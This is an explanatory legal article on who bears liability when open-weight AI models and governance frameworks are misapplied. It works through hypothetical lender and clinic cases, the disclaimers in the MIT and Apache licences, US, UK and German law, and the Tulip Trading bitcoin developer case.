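# Who is liable when open AI models and governance frameworks are misapplied

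## Publishers, adopters and the basic rules of liability

Companies, universities, standards bodies and government agencies give away much of the material that people use to build and manage artificial intelligence (AI). This material includes software, such as open-weight models, whose trained numerical values anyone can download and run. It also includes written advice, such as governance frameworks, which are published methods for managing the risks of AI and may take the form of a checklist, a catalogue of controls or a testing toolkit. Publishers usually attach terms disclaiming liability for what other people do with the material. How far those terms protect them depends on who is seeking compensation and on ordinary contract and injury law, nearly all of which is older than AI.

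Suppose a lender downloads a free model and a free governance checklist, and adapts the model to score loan applications. Its staff complete the half of the checklist on documentation but skip the rest, which covers testing for bias and reviewing refusals. Over the next year the lender wrongly refuses loans to several hundred people.

A publisher is anyone who releases a model, toolkit, licence text or framework for others to use. Here there are two, one for the model and one for the checklist. The lender is the adopter, the party that uses the material. The refused applicants are injured third parties, because the lender's use harmed them and they never agreed to the publishers' terms.

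An applicant would probably sue the lender, which made the decision, but might also sue a publisher for releasing something faulty. If the lender compensates the applicants, it might seek reimbursement from the model's publisher. The model's publisher could sue the lender if it broke a licence condition, and any publisher sued by an applicant would want the lender to cover its costs.

### Contract, negligence and product liability

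A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce because the parties consented to it. A model licence is a permission with conditions attached, and it can operate as a contract when the user accepts it. When anyone can download a model, it is not always clear whether a user has accepted the licence. Some publishers also put their list of forbidden uses on a separate web page. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms behind a hyperlink when the user had no real notice of them.

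The loan applicants have not agreed to any terms. The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002): "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." Eric Baker, a grill operator at the restaurant chain Waffle House, had agreed to take any dispute with the company to private arbitration. The company dismissed him after he had a seizure at work, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued. The Court let the agency seek back pay and damages for Baker because the agency had never agreed to arbitrate. Three dissenting justices thought Baker's agreement should limit what the agency could win for him. The refused applicants are further removed from any contract than the agency was, because the agency was seeking relief for someone who had signed one.

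English law relaxed the rule in 1999, so an outsider can sometimes enforce a contract term that benefits them. A contract still cannot impose obligations on outsiders. However, a publisher's terms can affect an outsider indirectly, because a court deciding whether the publisher took reasonable care may well consider the warnings it gave to adopters.

Someone with no contract usually has to rely on negligence. According to *Introduction to Tort Law* (US Congressional Research Service, 2023), a claimant ordinarily has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law recognises.

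A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm certain people. Without one there is no claim, however careless the defendant was. The duty does not need a contract. In the well-known British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman established that the manufacturer of her ginger beer owed her a duty of care, although a friend had bought the bottle. Breach means falling short of reasonable care. The lender's position looks weak here, because it had a checklist and left half of it undone. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm.

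The applicants' main difficulty is the kind of harm they suffered. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, and a person refused a loan has lost only money, or the chance of it.

A claim against the model's publisher is harder still. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) sets out the defences available in US law. Besides relying on the economic loss rule and the licence terms, the publisher can argue that it gave up control over later uses, so its conduct was too remote a cause. It can also argue that nobody can build irremovable safety features into a system designed for others to modify. The paper concludes that releasing the components of a dangerous system, which nobody can undo, may carry the least legal risk of any form of openness. By contrast, a developer that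 publishes its safety evaluations gives claimants documents they can use as evidence.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that releasing a model for free doesn't remove the reasons for requiring due care. Choi traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special treatment to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that shielded charities from lawsuits. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source AI in order to encourage it, while accepting that openness may increase misuse. Choi's view better describes ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs), but even if a free release is no excuse, the applicants still have to prove duty, breach, cause and a recognised injury.

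Product liability is a form of strict liability, meaning that the claimant does not have to prove fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) describes it as covering injury to "a buyer or third party", so it protects strangers as well as customers. The claimant generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury.

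Free AI material fits this badly. A free download may not count as a sale. A checklist is advice, and the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly treats software as a product but excludes information. Pure economic loss or discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability under the directive, so the applicants would struggle in Europe too. In the United States, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that judges who regard AI as a benefit to society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Claimants would then have to sue for negligence.

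Lending law still protects the applicants. In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had broken consumer protection and fair lending laws (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). According to the office, Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for disparate impact (a tendency to disadvantage one group more than another, whatever the intention) and had sent applicants inaccurate refusal notices. The office also said that one model used the average loan default rate of the applicant's school, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations. The state pursued Earnest as the adopter of the models and did not need to show who had written the software.

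### What a publisher can put in writing

A publisher's terms can include four kinds of clause. A warranty disclaimer states that the publisher makes no promise about quality or fitness. A limitation of liability excludes or caps what the publisher will pay for damage, whatever the cause. A behavioural-use clause forbids particular uses, such as harassment or unlawful surveillance. An indemnity requires the adopter to cover the publisher's losses from claims by outsiders. The table assumes that the adopter has accepted the terms and that a court would enforce them.

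| Term | Publisher | Adopter | Injured third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise nothing | Escapes claims that the material fell short of a promise | Carries the risk that the material doesn't work | Had no promise to rely on, and keeps any negligence claim |
| Cap what it pays | Pays the adopter little or nothing, even if careless | Absorbs its own loss, including what it paid to outsiders | Faces no cap, having agreed to none |
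| Forbid uses | Can end the licence or sue for breach, and can point to the ban if someone blames it | Loses its permission and may owe damages | Gains only if the ban changes what adopters do, and usually cannot enforce it |
| Demand indemnity | Can send the adopter the bill for an outsider's claim | Pays for its own mistakes and perhaps for the publisher's | Can still sue the publisher |

People often confuse the disclaimer with the cap because they tend to appear in the same licence. A publisher that only disclaims warranties could still face a negligence claim from the adopter, so it also wants the cap. Even with a cap, a publisher cannot exclude liability for gross negligence in civil-law countries (those, like France and Germany, whose private law rests on a code), according to Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source AI*.

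Forbidding uses is the only one of the four aimed at preventing the harm, and most publishers don't do it. Of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the Hugging Face website in January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% carried permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, and only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. Restrictions also get lost when other developers reuse a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that only 0.4% of use-restricting licence terms were carried over from a model to the software built on it.

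An indemnity protects a publisher only as far as the adopter can pay. If the adopter is a lender that goes bankrupt, a publisher that loses a lawsuit to a loan applicant must pay the applicant and is left with an unpaid claim against the lender.

### How adopters misapply things

Misapplication means using a model or framework outside its stated purpose or conditions. The simplest form is using it for the wrong purpose, as when a lender scores credit applications with a model that its publisher released for research on summarising text.

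Partial adoption, which was the lender's failing with the checklist, is harder to spot because it leaves a respectable amount of paperwork. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) studied it using the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The language model GPT-5.5 played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to the person running the system. Each role faced three awkward situations, such as an unexplained disparity in lending to a protected group, once with a conventional scoring model and once with a chatbot-style assistant for loan officers. The study ran each of the 24 combinations five times, and a language model scored the 120 answers.

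The simulated staff easily turned the framework into tasks for their own jobs, but struggled to get the work to someone with the authority to change anything. The framework also suited the scoring model better than the assistant, where much of the risk depends on how far loan officers rely on it. A language model playing a middle manager is weak evidence about real middle managers, and the two researchers do not offer the simulation as a prediction. But their results make it plausible that a lender could complete every form and still refuse loans to the wrong people.

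An adopter can also follow an outdated version of a framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) recounts that NIST released its framework in January 2023, added a profile for generative AI with more than 200 suggested actions in July 2024, and has since been revising the original. A lender still relying on a copy saved in 2023 would miss the profile and any revisions.

Alteration is mostly an issue for models, which an adopter may fine-tune (train further on new data) or strip of safeguards. Product liability depends on whether the defect existed when the product left its maker, so such changes shift blame from the developer to parties further down the supply chain. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that removing a model's guardrails should reduce the developer's liability and increase that of the deployer or user.

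Finally, an adopter may treat guidance as certification. A lender might tell a regulator that its system is safe because it "complies" with the NIST framework. But *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that the framework relies on self-assessment, whereas the standards of the international body ISO allow for outside audits and certificates. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that an organisation can follow the whole framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital.

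These differences affect who is liable. If someone altered the model, its publisher has a good argument that the alteration caused the harm. A half-finished checklist is evidence against the adopter, which knew what it was skipping. If the adopter used an old version, liability may depend on whether the publisher should have told people to stop using it.

### Shifting responsibility and evading it

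A party shifts responsibility when someone else takes it on and the law can hold them to it, but evades it when the injured person has nobody left to claim from. Evasion in this sense doesn't require bad faith, so a volunteer who posts a model with a standard disclaimer may evade responsibility without meaning to.

The same disclaimer can either decide which business bears a loss or leave the people harmed without compensation. If the lender is solvent and lending law reaches it, the applicants can pursue the lender, and the disclaimer only settles whether the lender or the publisher bears the loss. If the lender has closed and the publisher owed the applicants no duty, they recover nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract divides liability between deployer and provider, but not liability "to the person harmed". It also draws on the economist Steven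 Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law to raise the concern that, where several parties could each reduce a risk, a party with no exposure to liability has less reason to spend money on reducing it.

Long supply chains help companies avoid liability even when none of them plans it. One company may supply the data, another train the model, a third fine-tune it and a fourth deploy it. An injured person, such as a refused applicant, then has to prove how much each contributed, despite seeing less of the chain than any of them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users know best what they are using a system for but may not know about weaknesses that developers found earlier. Researchers call the limit of what each party can see the "accountability horizon". *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that companies know little about parts of the chain beyond their own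 contractual partners.

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes a rule, modelled on the US Superfund rules for cleaning up polluted land, that would make every contributor liable for its share and require any contributor claiming to owe less to prove it. Nobel and colleagues suggest a "duty to inquire", under which adopters would have to read the available documentation and warnings before relying on an open component, with more care expected as the stakes rise. That duty would make the lender liable, but it would not help applicants whose lender has no money.

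Four questions apply equally well to a licence, a court judgment, a framework and a statute:

1. What do the terms provide?
2. Whom do they bind?
3. What happens when an adopter misapplies the material?
4. Does responsibility pass to someone whom the law can hold to it, or does the injured person have nobody to claim from?

Reading the text will usually answer the question about terms but rarely the last question, which also depends on which laws cover the adopter, what kind of loss the injured person suffered, and whether anyone in the chain still has money.

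## The no-liability clause in the MIT and Apache licences

More than half of the most-downloaded open-weight models use one of two licences that lawyers wrote for ordinary software, the MIT License and the Apache License 2.0. The MIT licence is a family of short forms that grew out of wording from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The usual version has 171 words, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), and almost half of it is a disclaimer, according to *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025). The Apache License 2.0 dates from January 2004 and is much longer.

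Both licences allow any use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, only approves those that let people use the software in any field, so an adopter may put the same model into a video game or a hospital. The only way to breach the MIT licence is to leave out the copyright and permission notice when passing on copies. Careless or dangerous use doesn't breach either licence, so the publisher depends on the disclaimer for protection.

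### What the two texts provide

Both texts offer the software "as is", which in sales law means that the recipient takes it with whatever faults it has. They also exclude implied warranties, the promises that the law adds to a sale even if the seller never made them. These include merchantability (the product is of ordinary, acceptable quality), fitness for a particular purpose (it suits the job for which the buyer relied on the seller to choose it) and noninfringement (using it won't violate someone else's patent or copyright).

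Apache also excludes the warranty of title, a promise that the licensor had the right to provide the work. Under US law, a general phrase such as "as is" doesn't remove that warranty, according to AcaWiki's *The GPL Meets the UCC*, a summary of a legal article on another open-source licence. Unlike the MIT text, Section 7 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) also makes the adopter "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work".

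Both licences then limit liability (section 8 in Apache). The wording in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* is broader and blunter.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Authors and copyright holders | The licensor and every other contributor |
| Whose claims it covers | Names nobody, so on its face anyone's | Only claims by "You", meaning whoever uses the permissions in the licence |
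| What it excludes | "Any claim, damages or other liability" | Damages of every kind, with lost goodwill, work stoppage and computer failure as examples |
| Negligence | Covered only by the general word "tort" | Named |
| Conflict with local law | No exception | Gives way where the law requires, or where the parties agree otherwise in writing |

The Apache licence excludes liability for damages, including direct, incidental and consequential damages. If a faulty model crashed a clinic's booking system, the repair bill would be direct damage, and the fees lost from missed appointments would be consequential. The licence excludes both, even if someone had warned the contributor that such losses were possible.

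The Apache licence's exception for local law gives "deliberate and grossly negligent acts" as an example. Gross negligence is carelessness so extreme that many legal systems treat it almost like intent. The exception is meant to limit the clause to what each country's law allows. The MIT licence has no such exception, so a court that rejects part of its clause has to decide whether the rest still applies.

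Section 9 of the Apache licence lets an adopter that passes the software on sell support, a warranty or an indemnity with its copy. The adopter takes sole responsibility for what it offers and must indemnify the other contributors against any claims made against them because of that offer. This duty is much narrower than the general indemnity described in the previous section, because an adopter that offers none of these owes the publisher nothing under section 9.

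### How a licence nobody signs can bind

Almost nobody who downloads a model signs anything. The usual explanation is that copyright binds them to the licence anyway. Copying someone's code is infringement unless the owner permits it, so the owner can sue anyone who copies it without meeting the licence terms.

The leading American authority is the Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source group whose software, DecoderPro, let model railway enthusiasts program the chips that control their trains. Anyone could download it free under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing product and admitted that it contained parts of DecoderPro. The copied files lacked the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of what the company had changed, all of which the licence required.

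The trial court thought that Jacobsen had a claim for breach of contract at most, and refused to order the company to stop while the case went on. It based its reasoning on the difference between a covenant and a condition. A covenant is a promise, and someone who breaks it owes contract damages. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who ignores it is copying without permission. The difference mattered to Jacobsen because both sides accepted at the appeal hearing that there might be no way to calculate contract damages.

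The appeals court held that the licence's words "provided that" created conditions, and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider the order. It also rejected the argument that a person who gives code away has no economic interest for copyright to protect. Section 4 of the Apache licence also uses "provided that", and the MIT licence grants its permission "subject to the following conditions", so the court's reasoning fits both licences.

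The court did not consider disclaimers, and its reasoning does not easily apply to them. Jacobsen was a publisher suing a copier, whereas a disclaimer matters when a user sues the publisher, and nobody needs a copyright owner's permission to bring a negligence claim. In *Legal soundness comes to open source distribution* (2002), a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, Russell Nelson said legal scholars had told him that a licence which is not a contract cannot make users give up their warranty rights. Another participant asked whether any court had held that.

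A publisher can argue that a user who goes ahead after seeing the terms has accepted them by conduct, which makes a contract. It can also argue that without a contract the user probably has no implied warranty to give up, since the law reads those warranties into sales. Neither argument helps against a negligence claim from a user who never saw the terms.

Chae and colleagues explain that copyright protects human authorship, so an AI model's weights, which are produced by automated training, may not qualify. No court has settled the point. If weights aren't protected, users need no permission to copy them, and the licence can bind users only as a contract.

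### Where the clauses give way

In the United States, excluding a warranty is largely a matter of form. The Uniform Commercial Code provision, which New York has enacted as *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, requires a written exclusion of merchantability to mention the word and to be conspicuous, though "as is" is usually enough on its own. The conspicuousness requirement is why so many licences put the disclaimer in capital letters, but capitals give little notice to someone who saw only the tag "apache-2.0" on a download page. The provision also concerns buyers and goods, and a person who downloads free model weights may not count as a buyer, nor the weights as goods.

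The closest American case involved commercial software. Slashdot's *Washington Supreme Court Upholds Shrinkwrap Licensing* reported that in 2000 the court enforced a limit on damages in a paid program's licence. One reader thought the ruling was good for free software, which also comes without a warranty. The ruling is encouraging for publishers, but the customer had bought the program and had a contract with the seller.

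The UK restricts the clause's effect as well as its appearance. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract term or public notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude negligence liability for other losses only if it proves that the exclusion is reasonable. A user's awareness of the clause doesn't by itself show that the user accepted the risk. These rules cover only liability that arises in the course of a business, which includes the professions and public authorities, so they don't apply to hobbyists. Where the user is a consumer, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 imposes the same ban for death and personal injury.

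Publishers could try to use an exception in the 1977 Act. The Act's limits on negligence clauses don't extend to a contract "so far as it relates to" creating or transferring a right in copyright or other intellectual property, and a software licence is arguably such a contract. But a term about who pays for faulty output has little to do with intellectual property. The exception also covers only contracts. A publisher that describes its licence as a bare permission, to avoid having to show that users agreed to it, would seem to lose the exception but still be subject to the rules on notices.

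German law is stricter about the wording. Section 276(3) of the Civil Code, reproduced in teaching notes from the University of Mannheim, bars releasing anyone in advance from liability for intentional harm. Standard terms also cannot exclude liability for gross negligence, or for negligent injury to life, body or health, according to *Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen*, a guide to standard terms from the eastern Westphalia chamber of commerce (IHK Ostwestfalen). A blanket clause such as "all liability is excluded" fails completely, because courts will not cut it back to the part that would have been lawful. The MIT clause looks like this kind of clause. Apache's has a better chance of surviving because it makes an exception for deliberate and grossly negligent acts, but it covers bodily injury only through a vague reference to applicable law.

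A German volunteer may be little worse off if the clause is invalid. Kirchner-Freis's *Softwarerecht*, a set of lectures on software law, reports that most German legal writers treat a free download of open-source software as a gift. Under the Civil Code, the giver of a gift is liable only for intent and gross negligence. The Prototype Fund, which supports open-source projects in Germany, takes the same view and adds that givers are liable for defects they knowingly concealed.

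Neither licence chooses a governing law, so it is also often unclear which country's rules apply. In a dispute between a German clinic and the American company whose model it uses, a court might have to decide this before it considers the disclaimer.

Courts have tested very little of this on open-source software. Jacobsen's lawyers wrote, in a filing published by the railway project JMRI, that no appellate court had interpreted an open-source licence before their case. The law firm Proskauer's blog post *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008) said that judicial opinions on these licences were so rare that each one was of great interest. Germany has had numerous cases, largely because the activist Harald Welte sued companies that violated the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source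 code. Like Jacobsen's, those were claims by publishers against copiers. In the UK, Michael Peeters of the law firm Pinsent Masons told The Register (2006) that no court there had examined such licences and that a judge might imply warranties into them. The German gift theory comes from legal literature, and the argument about the British exception comes from the wording of the Act. Confident claims that the disclaimer works, or that it doesn't, are therefore predictions of what a court would do.

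### A clinic builds a triage tool

Suppose a clinic downloads an Apache-licensed language model that a company released free for general use. The clinic trains it further on old patient messages and uses it to sort new ones by urgency. One Friday the tool marks a man's description of chest pain as routine, and nobody reads the message until Monday. By then he has had a heart attack that leaves him unable to work. The clinic compensates him, scraps the tool and asks the company to cover its losses.

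The clinic's claim that the model was unfit for triage fails under section 7, because the publisher never promised that it was fit for anything. Section 8 excludes liability for negligence, including for the wasted development costs and lost income. The clinic's best hope is to show gross negligence, for instance by proving the publisher knew that the model underrated the seriousness of chest pain and did not disclose this. In Britain it could also argue that the exclusion was unreasonable. That looks difficult for a professional organisation that paid nothing, could have tested the model on its own records and chose to use it without a nurse checking the results.

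Many legal systems let a defendant who has paid compensation to an injured person seek a contribution from others who share the blame. It isn't clear that such a request is a claim for "damages" under section 8 of the Apache licence, and the MIT licence's phrase "any claim" would protect the publisher better.

The patient can also sue the publisher, and the clause does not protect it from that claim. Section 8 of the Apache licence limits contributors' liability only "to You", meaning someone who uses the permissions in the licence, which the patient never did. The MIT wording doesn't contain that limit, but a contract cannot bind someone who never agreed to it. If the publisher presented the disclaimer as a public notice, the British ban on excluding liability for personal injury would make it ineffective. In the European Union, product liability law also stops manufacturers from contracting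 out of their liability to injured people.

He still has to prove his case. His injury is physical, so he avoids the problem of purely economic loss that the loan applicants faced in the previous section. In Germany, section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)* makes anyone who negligently and unlawfully injures another person's body or health liable for the damage. The gift rule shouldn't affect his claim, because the publisher gave the model to the clinic, not to him. Whether people who publish free software owe a duty of care to strangers is a separate question, which the English courts considered in *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*.

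Even if the publisher owed the patient a duty of care, the patient would have to show what the publisher did wrong and that this caused his injury, although the clinic had retrained the model and left it unsupervised over a weekend. The publisher would probably cite the sentence in section 7 that makes adopters responsible for judging suitability. That sentence doesn't bind the patient, but it helps the publisher argue that it reasonably expected the clinic to test the model first.

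The publisher's documentation could help either side. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), an interview study of developers who publish generative models, quotes a model card (the information page that accompanies a model) that lists this limitation: "The model currently will offer medical diagnosis when prompted to do so". A publisher could present such a line as a warning that the clinic ignored, while the patient's lawyers would present it as proof that the publisher foresaw medical use and released the model anyway.

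In practice the patient would sue the clinic first, since it was treating him and its mistakes are easier to prove. He would have more reason to sue the publisher if the clinic had no money or too little insurance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the tort system encourages claims against the richest party, which in AI cases will often be the model's developer, whether or not it is the most to blame.

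If the publisher lost, it could not use the Apache licence to make the clinic reimburse it. Section 9 would apply only if the clinic had passed the model on with a warranty, for example by selling the tool to a neighbouring practice and guaranteeing that it would catch emergencies. Even then, the clinic would have to cover only claims arising from the guarantee, and the first patient's claim does not arise from it.

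### The case for the clause, and large companies

Defenders of the clause usually point to volunteer developers. Gomulkiewicz (1999) argues in *How Copyleft Uses License Rights to Succeed* that open-source developers donate their time for little except the respect of other programmers, so they won't accept the risk of a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. Without the disclaimer, only people who could afford insurance and lawyers would contribute. All software has bugs, and even successfully defending a case over one could ruin an individual. Gomulkiewicz quotes Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, warning that if authors lose the right to disclaim warranties, "they'll stop contributing free software to the world".

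Gomulkiewicz was a senior lawyer at Microsoft, and the proposed law he was arguing for would also have helped commercial publishers enforce their standard terms, but his argument about volunteers is still a good one. He also concedes that having no one to hold accountable when something goes wrong is a shortcoming of open-source software.

In a 2001 mailing-list exchange, *warranties*, the lawyer Carol Kunze argued that implied warranties make no sense for open-source software because there is no licence income to pay for them. AI developers tend to stress their lack of control. One developer interviewed for *Navigating Uncertainties* wanted a broad "MIT-style license" under which the owner takes no responsibility for what others do with a model, and said of misuse, "I don't have any control over who is abusing it." A publisher also cannot know how others will use its work, and the company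 in the example had never heard of the clinic.

These arguments are much weaker for a large company. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0. The download is free, but the Federal Circuit listed several ways publishers benefit from free software, including market share, reputation and improvements from outsiders. A company of Alibaba's size can buy insurance and hire lawyers, so the worry about shutting out contributors doesn't apply to it. Like a volunteer, it lacks control once people have downloaded the weights. But it chose to give up that control, and it could have offered the models only through its own servers, where it could monitor use and withdraw a faulty version.

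The company also knows more than the volunteer. It can't know about one clinic, but it knows what went into the training data and how the model did in tests. The Academic Free License, an open-source licence that includes a warranty about copyright, rests on similar reasoning. Its author explains in Linux Journal's *Allocation of the Risks* that the licensor should carry the risk that the code isn't original, because the licensor knows whether it is and the licensee has no way to find out. The same reasoning would make an AI company answerable for dangers that only its own tests could reveal. Prem AI's *Licences* goes further and describes an "accountability crisis", in which a profit-seeking organisation can release poor or even malicious code under a friendly licence and disown the results.

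The clause still gives a sensible result between Alibaba and a clinic in most cases, because the clinic knows its patients, can test the model before relying on it, and can buy a product with a warranty instead. The exception is a serious defect that the publisher knew about and did not disclose, where the law on gross negligence and concealment already overrides the clause in many countries. None of the defenders' arguments justifies making the patient bear the loss, because he never chose the free model over a paid one.

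Some of the national rules treat volunteers and companies differently, although the licences don't. The British limits apply to businesses but not to hobbyists. The German gift theory, as Kirchner-Freis describes it, covers software acquired on its own and free of charge. A company that supplies a free model as part of a paid hosting or support deal might therefore lose the lenient treatment that givers receive and be liable to its customer for ordinary negligence.

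## Tulip Trading v van der Laan: do volunteer developers owe a duty of care?

Tulip Trading v van der Laan is the best-known English case on what developers of free software owe to strangers. In 2021 Tulip Trading sued fifteen software developers and a Swiss association, alleging that they controlled four related bitcoin networks. The company belonged to the family of Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist living in England who claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous author of the 2008 paper that proposed bitcoin.

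A bitcoin's owner needs a secret code, called a private key, to move it from its address on a public ledger. Tulip said it owned bitcoin at two addresses, worth about $4 billion in April 2021. Wright said that hackers took the keys from his home office computers in Surrey in February 2020, and that the copies in his cloud storage disappeared because they synchronised with the originals. The developers doubted there had been a hack. They asked why the thieves had never moved the coins, and why Wright had wiped his hard drives afterwards.

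Tulip wanted the court to make the developers write a patch, a small change to the software, that would give it back control of the coins, or else pay compensation. It didn't accuse them of taking part in the hack. It compared itself to someone whose life savings are in a locked safe that only one locksmith can open. The developers replied that they belonged to a large, shifting group of contributors, and that the people whose computers process the transactions would refuse to run such a patch. They may not have been volunteers, because Tulip alleged that they were paid for their work.

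### Why the High Court dismissed the claim

The developers lived abroad, so Tulip needed permission to sue them in England, which required showing a real prospect of winning. In *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association & Ors*, Falk (2022) assumed that Tulip could prove its version of the facts and still found that it had no real prospect of winning.

Tulip mainly argued that the developers were fiduciaries, people who have undertaken to act for someone else and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee must. Falk thought this poorly described a changing group of programmers who had never promised to stay. The patch would help only Tulip, and it might harm a rival claimant to the coins or upset users who expected that nobody could move bitcoin without a key. A rival could also sue the developers in another country, where an English order wouldn't protect them.

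Tulip also claimed in negligence. Since it had lost only money, it needed a special relationship with the developers, which usually means that they had taken on some responsibility towards it. It was also complaining that they had failed to help, and English law generally doesn't require people to protect others from third parties unless they created the danger or accepted responsibility for preventing it. Falk was also worried about the number of possible claimants, since anyone who had lost a key, or said so, could demand that the developers investigate, on a network where owners are anonymous. Owners could keep spare copies of their keys, whereas it was "far from obvious" that developers could insure themselves.

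Falk left room for narrower duties. Developers who change the software might arguably have to take care not to harm users, for example by adding a malicious bug. If they really controlled the networks, it was "conceivable" that they had some duty to fix defects that threatened the system's operation. Neither duty helped Tulip, because the software was working as its designers intended.

### The MIT disclaimer

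The main bitcoin software carries the MIT licence, and its developers relied on the licence's disclaimer. Tulip replied that the licence was irrelevant because its complaint was not about the software's reliability or use.

James Ramsden, the developers' barrister, argued that a public disclaimer of liability is evidence that the developers never took on responsibility, so it can stop a duty from arising even if Tulip never agreed to it. The Court of Appeal had reasoned this way in the 1990s about estate agents who disclaimed responsibility for the acreage they gave for a property.

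Falk accepted that the disclaimer was relevant but dismissed the claim without relying on it. She wasn't sure that a reasonable reader would take the disclaimer's broad wording to mean that a network's controllers accept no responsibility for any aspect of running the network.

This use of the clause may be better for publishers than the contractual one, because it could work against people who never saw the licence. It suits claims for lost money, which usually depend on the defendant having accepted responsibility. Someone physically injured by a product doesn't normally need to show that, so the disclaimer would be much less useful against the clinic's patient in the previous section.

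### Why the Court of Appeal let it continue

Tulip won its appeal in February 2023. In *Tulip v Van der Laan*, Birss (2023), with whom the other two judges agreed, started with a developer who adds a feature that benefits him and weakens the owners' security. If the law forbids that, it already requires developers to put the owners' interests before their own, and Birss found it hard to see how that duty could be anything but fiduciary.

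He then considered bugs. Anyone can propose a change to the bitcoin software, but only people with the password to its GitHub code database can make it. An owner who found a bug and wrote the fix would still need the developers to accept it. Owners had therefore arguably entrusted their property to the developers, who might have to act in good faith to fix bugs that people reported. A duty to rescue stolen coins would go further, but it would also require a code update.

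Birss didn't think competing interests ruled out a duty, since trustees often make decisions that favour one beneficiary over another. Tulip had also changed its case, so that the duty would arise only after a court had decided who owned the coins. The developers would no longer have to judge that themselves.

The argument depends on the developers having the control that Tulip alleged. Birss held that Falk had accepted a disputed fact when she described the developers as a fluctuating and unidentified body. He cited the legal scholar Angela Walch, who argues that bitcoin's decentralised governance is a myth. He also noted that other academics disagree, so only a trial could resolve the question.

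Lawyers quoted in the New Law Journal's *Radical cryptoassets claim given go-ahead* (2023) seem to have overstated the effect of a win for Tulip when they warned that anyone who had ever contributed open-source code would owe duties to all its users.

Birss's reasoning applies to people who hold the only password to a live system where others keep their property, and a programmer who once contributed a few lines does not have that power.

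### How the claim ended

The trial never took place, and the Swiss association settled. By October 2023, most of the developers were asking for an early trial on whether Tulip owned the coins and whether the claim was fraudulent (Mellor, 2023, *Tulip Trading Ltd v Bitcoin Association for BSV*). Tulip accepted that both were serious issues. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported plans for a 15-day hearing on those questions and on whether the hack had happened.

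Wright then lost a separate case about whether he was Satoshi. A reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN quotes the judge's finding that he had engaged in "the deliberate production of false documents to support false claims". Tulip gave notice on 16 April 2024 that it was dropping its claim, according to Law360's *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim* (2024).

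The Court of Appeal therefore decided only that the claim was arguable enough to go to trial. Birss wrote that he was not finding that a fiduciary duty existed. No court in the case ruled on who controlled the networks, who owned the coins or whether anyone had stolen the keys.

The Court of Appeal did not analyse negligence either. Tulip had argued that its negligence claim depended on the fiduciary one, so when the fiduciary claim survived, the court let the negligence claim proceed too. Birss did not mention the MIT licence. Only Falk reasoned in detail about an ordinary duty of care in this case, and the Court of Appeal overturned her decision.

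Birss's argument would be weaker for an AI model. Bitcoin owners couldn't install a fix for themselves, but a clinic can retrain or replace its own copy of a model, and the publisher can't reach that copy. Falk's objections would also be weaker, because a patient's injury is physical and the publisher made the model that contributed to it.

### Charitable immunity

Choi uses the comparison with charitable immunity to challenge a tacit assumption that the label "open source" automatically protects a developer. Critics of open AI models have mostly argued about whether particular models deserve the label, but Choi thinks the label should make no difference to liability. American courts adopted charitable immunity in the nineteenth century. In 1876 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a charitable hospital that had chosen its staff carefully was not liable for their negligence towards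 a charity patient.

Courts gave three reasons for the rule. Donors had given their money for a particular purpose, and paying damages would divert it. A patient who accepted free care had implicitly given up the right to sue. Donors might also stop giving if their money went to claimants.

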